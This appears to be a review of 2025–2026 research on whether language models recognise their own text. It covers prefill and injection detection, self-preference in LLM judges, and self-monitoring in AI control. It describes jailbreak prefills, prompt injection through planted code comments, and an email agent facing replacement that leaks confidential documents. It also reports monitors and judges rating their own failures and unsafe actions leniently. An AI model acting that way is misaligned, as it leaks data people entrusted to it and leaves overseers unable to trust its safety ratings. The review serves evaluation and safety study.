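*From Simulation to Enaction* reports a related experiment on Llama 3.1 70B. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the same request about haggis. They told the model to answer and then report whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. After the model answered but before it gave its verdict, they replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from the other prompt in the pair.

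This could change the model's report in both directions. If the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the stored haggis request, it could wrongly report an insertion. They produced such false alarms in all eight topic areas, but the swap had to come at the right moment. They also inserted "Haggis is" after the open request. The model flagged this insertion, and they then swapped in the haggis request. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. The swap reduced it to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

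The swap replaces the question as well as any intention formed in response to it, so it can't isolate the effect of the intention. If the model takes the question to be about haggis, it has good reason to flag an answer about pizza, whatever it had planned to say. The detections before the swap are more informative, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so poor quality and irrelevance don't explain why the model flagged it. But the researchers chose these five topics because short insertions reliably triggered detection there. The model could also have worked out afterwards which food it would normally name, since the chat version settles on a favourite topic much more consistently than the base version.

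The verdict does not seem to depend on the low entropy that models show on their own text. When the researchers transferred only the part of the swap related to entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same, while transferring the rest reproduced the full effect. A model's reaction to its own text may therefore differ from its report on that text.

### Altered histories

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model notices an insertion in practice, which neither experiment above shows. They used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in an invented earlier turn. Afterwards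 they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its previous content.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the text that had been inserted into its reasoning and went against its usual preference, but only 9% of the invented earlier turns. It never flagged untouched text, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. Four of the eight models scored above chance. Other prompts raised the detection rate, to as much as 95% for Opus 4.5 on altered reasoning, but warning models beforehand also made them disown more unaltered text.

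A separate measure, called resistance, counts how often a model returned to its usual preference. Opus 4.5 did so in 49% of cases with altered reasoning, and in about half of these it did not flag the insertion when asked. With inserted openings, it more often did the opposite, flagging the words as foreign but still ending up with the answer they supported (28% of cases).

Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's preference. In every model, such opposition multiplied the odds of resisting by between 6.5 and 32. Detection depended more on style. Claude models flagged altered reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and less often when its author had imitated examples of the Claude models' own writing. This looks more like ordinary recognition of style than a comparison with a stored intention, although the experiment did not examine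 activations.

In longer transcripts, models' answers also depended on features unrelated to authorship. On records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successes. A software tool had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 gave these tags as a reason for its verdict. Removing them changed the results substantially. Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88% of transcripts in which the earlier turns attributed to it showed seriously harmful actions. Researchers can't easily get the model to write such transcripts itself, so there is no control to show whether it would also deny writing harmful text of its own.

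In a further test, 14 models read the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an untouched one in 80% of random comparisons. Since every model saw the same conversations, the untouched turns were not its own work either, so the test measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't fit.

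### Disowning harmful answers

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) began ten open-weight models' replies to harmful requests with words chosen to make them comply, let the models finish, and then asked each model Lindsey's question of whether it had meant to say that. Among replies where the inserted words had changed whether the model refused, the models still said 25.3% were intended. Qwen3 14B was best at telling its normal replies from those that began with inserted words. It said it had intended about 87% of the normal replies and 13% of the others.

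These two kinds of reply differ in content as well as authorship, since the normal reply was typically a refusal and the other was harmful. The researchers therefore also inserted harmless, irrelevant openings of the same length. The Qwen models claimed the resulting replies as their own about as often as their normal ones, so their apparent recognition depended on harmful content. The two Gemma models tested this way reacted to harmless insertions at least as strongly as to harmful ones, which is better evidence that they detected the insertion itself.

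The wording of the question mattered too. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not someone had. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B distinguished tampered from untampered responses, by 24 and 27 percentage points respectively.

To find out what produced the disavowals, Nguyen and colleagues removed the activation direction linked to refusal from six models. The difference between normal and attacked replies shrank to within six points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also reduced the difference in some models, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. For most of these models, though, disavowing a reply seems closely related to judging that it should not have been given.

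### Noticing an earlier injection

A purer test of access to earlier activations leaves no clue in the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. Any evidence had to come from the stored results of that earlier turn.

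The model answered "yes" to a plain question with a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The same injections shifted answers to factual questions with clear answers by less than 0.2 points, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. But the injections shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift in answers the model is unsure of.

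The model's internal state also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. In the best set-up, it correctly indicated "programming" almost every time that was the injected concept, but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may show only that the injected pattern persists, without the model recognising it as an intrusion. Results also varied between models. The document that helped Qwen reduced the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%.

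Disowning a harmful answer and noticing an injected concept probably rely on different mechanisms, even though both can look like self-recognition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which removing refusal directions raised the detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. When Nguyen and colleagues performed a similar operation on the same model, it almost entirely lost its ability to disown attacked replies.

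### The mirror-test objection

In the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it touches the mark after seeing its reflection. In an informal version for chatbots, someone pastes the model's last reply back to it as a user message. The model passes if it says the words are its own.

The objection is that a short program with no model of itself could do the same by logging what it prints, comparing each new message with the log, and reporting any match. Defenders of the test reply that it is meant to measure whether a system can match another speaker's words to its own, but by that standard the program passes too. The pasted reply also lacks an equivalent of the mark, because it gives the model no information about itself that isn't already in the conversation. An inserted word is a closer equivalent,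 since the model has to notice that something in its own turn is wrong.

The objection applies to the other experiments to different degrees, depending on what a program without a self-model would need in order to pass.

| Test | What the program would need |
|---|---|
| Pasting a reply back | A log and a text comparison |
| Transcripts with leftover tags (Wang and colleagues) | A search for the tags |
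| Harmful insertions in Qwen models (Nguyen and colleagues) | A filter for harmful content |
| Insertions about preferences (Wang and colleagues) | A classifier trained on the model's style and usual choices |
| Planted word (Lindsey), swapped question (*From Simulation to Enaction*) and earlier injection (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Access to the model's activations |

The simple form of the objection doesn't apply to the experiments in the last row, because the visible text is the same with and without the intervention. A program that reads only text would give the same answer both times. The experiments still don't establish a self-concept, because a program that could read the activations might pass with a simple check for anomalies. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and co-workers found that models which detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matched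 changes to the input text. This suggests that the models detect something unusual but don't identify it as interference with their internal state.

### Useful to defenders, awkward for evaluators

Attackers use prefills to get past refusals, for instance by starting the model's reply with "Sure, here is". A model that recognised that it had not written these words could stop and refuse. In an example hand-picked by Wang and colleagues, the assistant in a transcript boasted of identity theft. When asked to continue, Claude Opus 4.5 said that these were not things it would say and declined to help.

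Training models to do this more reliably may make them easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to claim their normal replies and disown attacked ones. All six models with at least 8 billion parameters improved, but the attacks also succeeded more often on most of the nine, by up to 28.6 points. The researchers suggest that training on conversations with inserted text also changed how the models continue such text. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. The researchers recommend a separate filter for harmful output instead of relying on the model's own report, which in their set-up comes only after the model has written the harmful answer.

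To test whether a model would continue an act of sabotage, safety evaluators may give it a made-up history in which it has already begun one. If the model stops because it can tell that the history isn't its own, the result is weak evidence of what it would do after starting the sabotage itself, and developers may overestimate how safe it is. Control schemes that edit a model's output, such as trusted editing, have a similar problem.

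Evaluators can make insertions harder to detect by imitating the model's style and removing stray formatting, but attackers can do the same. The context may contain nothing that distinguishes an evaluator's false turn from an attacker's, so a model trained to reject one will probably reject the other.

Evaluators also can't count on a model to mention what it has noticed. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the replaced turn, and only rarely. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), a summary of related experiments by some of the same researchers, also describes the ability as shallow and rarely spontaneous. Yet Opus 4.5 often returned to its own preference without flagging the insertion, even when asked. So if a model never questions its history in a transcript, that is only weak evidence that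 the inserted turns didn't affect the result.

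## Models that judge their own outputs in evaluations

A model that grades answers usually has only the text as evidence of who wrote it. Developers use these judges in benchmarks, where they score or compare answers from many models to produce a ranking. In reinforcement learning, a judge can act as the reward model, so its scores determine what another model learns to do. In alignment tests, a judge reads a record of a model's behaviour and decides whether the model did something harmful or dishonest. Judges are popular largely because they are cheap. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) puts the cost of having models score its answers at about $78, compared with $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

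The best available judge is often one of the models under test or a closely related model. In a benchmark, a judge that favours its own text raises its own ranking. A biased judge can do more damage as a reward model, because each round of training pushes the trained model further towards the judge's preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that a model which improves itself in this way may learn to satisfy its own preferences without getting better at the task. In an alignment test, a judge may overlook a fault because it has the same fault.

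### Better, familiar or recognised

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs above those of others. The outputs may be better, in which case the higher rating is correct. The judge may also overrate text that is easy for it to predict, which includes text in its own style. Or it may recognise the outputs as its own and favour them for that reason. These explanations differ in which other texts should also get higher ratings.

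| Why the judge prefers its own text | Whose text should also gain | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| It is better | Anyone's, if it is equally good | Nothing, because the verdict is right |
| It is familiar | Anyone's, if the judge finds it equally predictable | A judge with a different style |
| The judge recognises it | Only text that the judge takes for its own, rightly or wrongly | Disguising the author |

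Early studies had trouble separating these explanations because they mostly used summaries and chat, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming problems (MBPP+), all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The informative pairs are those with exactly one correct answer.

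Much of the self-preference in strong models was for answers that were correct. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks, and they chose their own answers more often. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in an informative pair on MATH500, it was right 96.6% of the time. This is limited evidence of fairness, because a judge that always picked its own answer would also be right whenever that answer was correct, and a strong model competing with much smaller ones usually has the correct answer.

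Chen and colleagues therefore also measure harmful self-preference, which is the probability

$$P(\text{judge picks its own answer} \mid \text{only the other answer is correct}).$$

For Qwen2.5 72B, this was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Over all questions, including those that both models got right, it chose its own answer only 55% and 52% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

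The same bias can matter little for a ranking and a great deal for oversight. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula for how far a judge overstates its own win rate. Let $a$ be the share of informative pairs in which the judge's answer is the correct one, $h$ the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is wrong, and $l$ the rate when it is right. The overstatement is

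$$(1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l).$$

For example, with $a = 0.90$, $h = 0.86$ and $l = 0.98$, the judge overstates the model's accuracy by 0.086 − 0.018, or about 7 percentage points. That might be tolerable for a leaderboard, but the judge would be nearly useless for catching its own errors, because it accepts 86% of them.

An 86% rate still doesn't show that Qwen recognised its own answers. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem will probably make the same mistake while judging the answer, and so accept it. It may also judge badly because the question is too hard for it. In both cases the judge would be just as likely to accept another model's wrong answer.

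Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, while the better answer on the other side stayed the same. They call the difference self-preference only if the judge gives its own wrong answer a higher probability than the replacement:

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer. They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, a panel of outside models decided which answer was worse. This method comes from *Beyond the Surface* (2025). The table gives some of the results, in percentage points.

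| Judge and task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge questions | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |
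| GPT-4, single-sentence news summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, news highlights | 46.8 | −22.2 |

On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This average includes negative values from some judges that favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which cancel out part of the bias that remains elsewhere. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias, although the maths figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from only 20 wrong answers.

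Shared mistakes probably don't explain the remaining self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were noisier but consistent with the main ones. A judge that merely agreed with the answer should have rated its own response and the replacement alike. This leaves familiarity and recognition as the main candidate explanations.

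### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Their three judges showed self-preference on news summaries before any further training. If two models judged the same pairs of summaries by the same standard, their average probabilities of choosing their own summaries would add up to 1. The sum was higher for every pair of models.

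The causal claim was tested by asking versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 fine-tuned for recognition which summary was better. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even on summaries from the dataset the model had not trained on. The link also exists for individual pairs of summaries. Kendall's τ measures how similarly two lists of scores order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For GPT-3.5 on single-sentence summaries, τ between its confidence that a summary was its own and its confidence that the summary was better rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after training on 500 articles. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

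The researchers accept that a correlation doesn't prove causation, and they offer three further checks. The first tests whether causation runs the other way, so that a model identifies summaries as its own because they are better. Judges slightly preferred the original model's summaries to those of the fine-tuned versions (an average of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference), so the training had not improved the writing. But this check does not rule out the quality heuristic, because a judge may still use its own assessment of quality to decide authorship.

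Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and on always answering "1" or answering at random. These models lay on the same line. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuning procedure did not create the link. But the result can also count against their hypothesis, because if models that were never trained on recognition show the same relation, both answers could depend on something else, such as a judgment of quality.

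The last check labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On single-sentence summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the text that carried their own name. Llama 2 showed no clear change, and neither did any model on the highlights. So some judges favour a text when a label names them as the author, which is different from recognising unlabelled text.

The results of Roytburg and colleagues weaken this case further. On these two news datasets, both GPT models gave a lower probability to their own worse summaries than to other models' worse summaries. The comparison used only 59 to 173 summaries for each model and dataset, and GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were worse. Still, it suggests that much of the original self-preference on this task came from difficulty in judging summaries.

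### Training judges to claim a text

St. Amand and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.0 30B and Llama 3.1 8B to pick out their own text, using about a hundred prompts for each kind of writing. Each trained model then ranked its base model's answers and those of other models by quality, without being asked about authorship.

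The two models moved their own answers up the most when the training resembled the judging task. After training on pairs of open-ended chat replies in the user turn, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 ranks on average and Qwen by 0.45. After training on single texts in the user turn, the gains were 0.14 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.37 for Qwen. Training on texts in assistant turns, or on other kinds of writing, had weaker and less consistent effects.

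Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. Yet when it had to choose the better of two texts, training made it choose its own more often, by 31 percentage points. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the result may be noise, or that the smallest model could not extend a choice between two texts to a ranking.

Training might also have changed the judges' rankings by making them more sensitive to style in general, regardless of authorship. To check, the researchers trained two models to claim another model's text as their own, and both then ranked that model's answers higher. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim the text of Qwen 3.0 30B, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before, and Qwen, trained to claim the text of GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

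This is the best evidence so far that changing which texts a judge identifies as its own can change which texts it prefers. It doesn't show that the idea of authorship causes the change. The training rewarded a model for picking text in Qwen's style, so the model could have learned to pick that style whatever question it was asked. The switch from choosing to ranking makes this less likely, but Llama's failure shows that the transfer isn't reliable. A useful control would be to train a model to pick the same texts as the work of "author A", with no mention of itself, and test whether its preferences shift as much.

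The experiment also does not show how untrained judges behave. St. Amand and colleagues trained the ability into their judges and then observed a preference, but a judge in ordinary use may have too little of the ability for it to matter. They did not measure whether the changed rankings were less accurate. Still, a few hundred examples were enough to change two judges' rankings, so post-training on a related task could accidentally produce the same bias.

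### Familiarity as the rival explanation

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict. They found that models rated outputs with low perplexity higher than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference would follow even if the model did not recognize the text as its own. This is compatible with the earlier finding that predictability is not why Llama 3 8B claims texts as its own, since a model can use one clue to rate a text and another to say who wrote it.

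*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests both explanations on the same data. Its judges answer yes-or-no questions about an output, such as whether a program passes a certain test, and a computer can check their answers. The main measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

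The most extreme result is GPT-5's on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. On the tests that both GPT-5 and one rival failed, the ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark has about 32 tests per problem, so the 337 failures may come from a few dozen programs or fewer. Most other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2 on this benchmark.

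For the nine judges with open weights, the researchers then compared outputs of similar predictability. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas". Predictability therefore doesn't explain all of the bias on code, while little bias remained on the other two benchmarks.

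Recognition separated the cases better. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for their own programs that they failed to claim. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smallest on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). This fits the recognition hypothesis, but the quality heuristic could produce the same pattern, because a judge that thinks a faulty program is good will tend to both pass it and claim it.

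### Disguising the author

If recognition causes self-preference, hiding the clues to authorship should reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with five judges, ranging from Qwen2.5 7B to DeepSeek-V3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's in pairs where only one was correct. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of these comparisons, but its answer was correct in 66%. Across all judges, in the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming to have written an answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63.

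Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. To test whether the edits had helped by making the answer worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had not written them. Those judges' preferences changed much less. In a separate check on 500 examples, human raters found the original and edited versions equally good. Rewriting computer programs in another style without changing what they did also reduced recognition and improved the verdicts.

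This remedy affects familiarity as well as recognition. Small edits make a text much less predictable to the model that wrote it, and some methods for detecting AI text rely on this. The synonyms may therefore have made the answer less familiar to the model that wrote it, and this alone could have lowered its rating.

Mahbub and Feng tried a stronger disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. If judges only preferred a familiar style, the paraphrase should have removed much of their own answer's advantage. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges relied on the content instead and chose the answer they agreed with. Agreement is also a sensible clue to authorship when the style is the same, because a model that would choose option B is more likely to have written the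 answer for option B.

The researchers then put style and agreement in conflict by pairing the judge's chosen option with the other model's explanation, and the other model's option with the judge's explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the other model's correct option when it came with their own explanation, while the two weaker judges became less likely to. The stronger models may also have written better explanations, so this test does not fully isolate the effect of style.

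Hiding which model wrote an answer cannot remove the part of self-preference that comes from agreement. A model acting as judge has to use its own beliefs about what is correct, and an answer it wrote will usually match them.

### Siblings and students

Self-preference can extend to models that do not share the judge's weights. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates the two effects with a regression that predicts the score a judge gives an answer. In simplified form, it is

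$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{noise}.$$

$S$ is a reference score for the answer's quality, $\delta_j$ measures how lenient judge $j$ is, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the reference. Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus it gives those of other members of its family $F$. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that this study found a family bonus after allowing for quality.

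The rubric experiments also suggest that judges favour models from their own family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed the failures of its relative GPT-OSS 120B at 12 times the rate for unrelated models. GPT-OSS 120B was more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards itself, with ratios of 9.0 and 6.0, though GPT-5's errors may also be harder to spot. On HealthBench, where the reference is a majority vote of five judges, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 11 points out of 100 and two larger models in its family by 8 and 6. The Llama 4 models were harder on themselves and on each other than on unrelated models, so favouring one's own family is common but not universal.

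A judge may also favour a model from another developer. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes judges that rated "student" models, each trained on text generated by one of the judges. Each judge favoured its own students, and the bias was stronger when the student was small or the question was subjective. Developers often train on text from other companies' models, so a judge can have students that no one has listed as related to it.

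Familiarity easily explains both effects, since siblings and students write much like the judge. Recognition can explain them only if the judge mistakes their text for its own. This is possible, because the evaluators tested by Desai and colleagues usually mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. The design of *Who Judges Matters* could help decide between the two explanations. Its judges never see their own outputs, and it records how predictable each answer is to each judge to see how much of the family effect this predictability explains.

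### Other remedies

Concealing the models' names does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to increase. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias.

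The format of the verdict matters more. On IFEval, open-weight judges showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a rubric or gave it a score. Direct comparison may make it easier for judges to recognize their own answers, as it does in recognition tests.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found the most harmful self-preference when judges answered at once, less when they reasoned step by step, and least in judges trained to reason at length. The judges trained to reason were different checkpoints, trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning was not the only difference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step version with their control and got inconsistent results, with more self-preference in some Qwen models. In the rubric study, a higher reasoning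 setting did not reduce the bias of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. Reasoning could help a judge solve the problem and so reject wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. That would reduce harmful self-preference as Chen and colleagues measure it, without making the judge treat its own errors and those of others more equally.

Using several judges has a clearer effect. The rubric study took the majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 alone to 4.2 with the five judges, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where the bias was already small, no judge showed a significant change.

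A majority vote can correct for one judge's bias, but not for a mistake that most of the judges make. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so its self-preference can hardly explain most of the remaining 4.2. The other judges must also have passed GPT-5's failures more readily than those of unrelated models, probably because GPT-5's were subtler. The five judges also agreed more often than chance on tests that every model had failed, where agreement beyond chance can only come from shared errors.

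The study attributes most of the committee's benefit to accurate members and a smaller part to the number of families. The regression behind this claim does not clearly support it, because it predicts the average bias of the members judging individually, not the bias of their joint verdict. That average was also higher in committees with more accurate members.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from outside the model families being tested. This can make the judgments less accurate, because the models that solve a task best also tend to judge it best, and they may all be among those being tested. Some of the tested models may also have been trained on the judge's outputs. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to know which models' outputs were in each tested model's training data, and developers often do not publish that information.

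## Models that monitor their own actions

A monitor reads the actions of an AI agent and scores how risky or faulty they look, so that a program or a person can block the worst. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing code or sending email. Monitors are part of AI control, a set of safety measures meant to work even if a model acts against its developers.

The monitor may run on the same weights as the agent it watches, because a developer's most capable model is usually also the one best able to follow what a capable agent is doing. If the monitoring question is sent as the next message in the agent's conversation, the program can also save compute by reusing its work on the earlier messages. Coding agents that review their own changes often work this way. Control researchers still use self-monitors. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, three large agent models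 scored the steps of their own episodes.

A judge that ranks competing texts may favour its own, but a monitor usually sees only one action and has nothing to compare it with. The concern is that a monitor may rate an action more leniently because it took the action itself.

### One action in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, a study from March 2026, ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the same actions in three formats. In the baseline, the action appears in a user turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and rates it in one reply. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

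The researchers also compared on-policy actions, which the rater had generated, with off-policy actions from another model or a person. "On-policy" is slightly imprecise for the previous-turn format, because the researchers recorded an action in one run and pasted it into the assistant turn of another. This should matter little, since inserted words produce the same activations as generated ones. But any hidden reasoning that led to the action is missing from the second run.

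The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software with tests that show whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) works. The researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed, so that wrong patches would be plausible, and had models rate how correct each patch was. For a second task, on security, they used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. They planted code comments written as fake maintainers' notes asking for unsafe practices. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, then had models rate the patch's risk or decide whether to approve it.

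Two further tasks involved using a computer. One was entirely off-policy and had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant that handled a company's email faced replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Bad patches gained the most

In the baseline, the ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the model's own patches, AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

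The AUROC fell because the monitor's ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. A developer can't fully correct this by raising the approval threshold. That would work if every rating had risen by the same amount, which would have left their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

An idealised case shows how many failing patches a monitor could miss as a result. Suppose the ratings of passing and failing patches follow two normal curves of equal width, and a developer sets a threshold that catches 95% of failing patches in the baseline. If only the failing patches' ratings then rise, by enough to lower the AUROC to 0.92, the same threshold catches 63% of failing patches. If they rise enough to lower it to 0.89, the threshold catches 54%.

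The AUROC figures come from a single example, and the paper is inconsistent about which model was the monitor. The plot shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's for comparison, but the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. A baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a reviewer judging difficult patches. In the comments on *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers' post about the study, one reader noticed that nearly all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and wondered whether the ratings carried much information about quality.

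On the security task, models rated their own unsafe patches as less risky when the patches appeared in an assistant turn. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment. That could be a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio alone does not show how many unsafe patches the monitor would approve.

In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but at 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it.

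The computer-use results leave out cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. Some models readily deny writing harmful text that someone else has inserted into their turn. Leaving out such cases may make models look more lenient than they are overall.

Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not every model showed it on every task. On prepared (off-policy) essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essay as their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 20B were more lenient, by at most 0.7 points. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that lenient shifts were more common on this task.

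### Being told is not enough

Telling a model that it had written an unsafe patch hardly changed how risky it rated the patch. The researchers kept the patch in a user turn and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its origin. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The risk rating fell well below all three when the patch was the model's own and appeared in an assistant turn.

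Tests that only name the author can therefore miss the problem. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a self-preference evaluation. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, it measures whether a model rates a transcript better when told that Claude wrote it. The effect was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that stated authorship barely affects the two stronger models. But it barely affected the older models either, so the test can't show whether newer models judge actions in their own turns leniently.

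Authorship alone is not enough to make a model lenient either. The post reports that in the baseline, models rated their own patches about as strictly as those of other models. The leniency appeared when an action was the model's own by both its origin and its place in the conversation.

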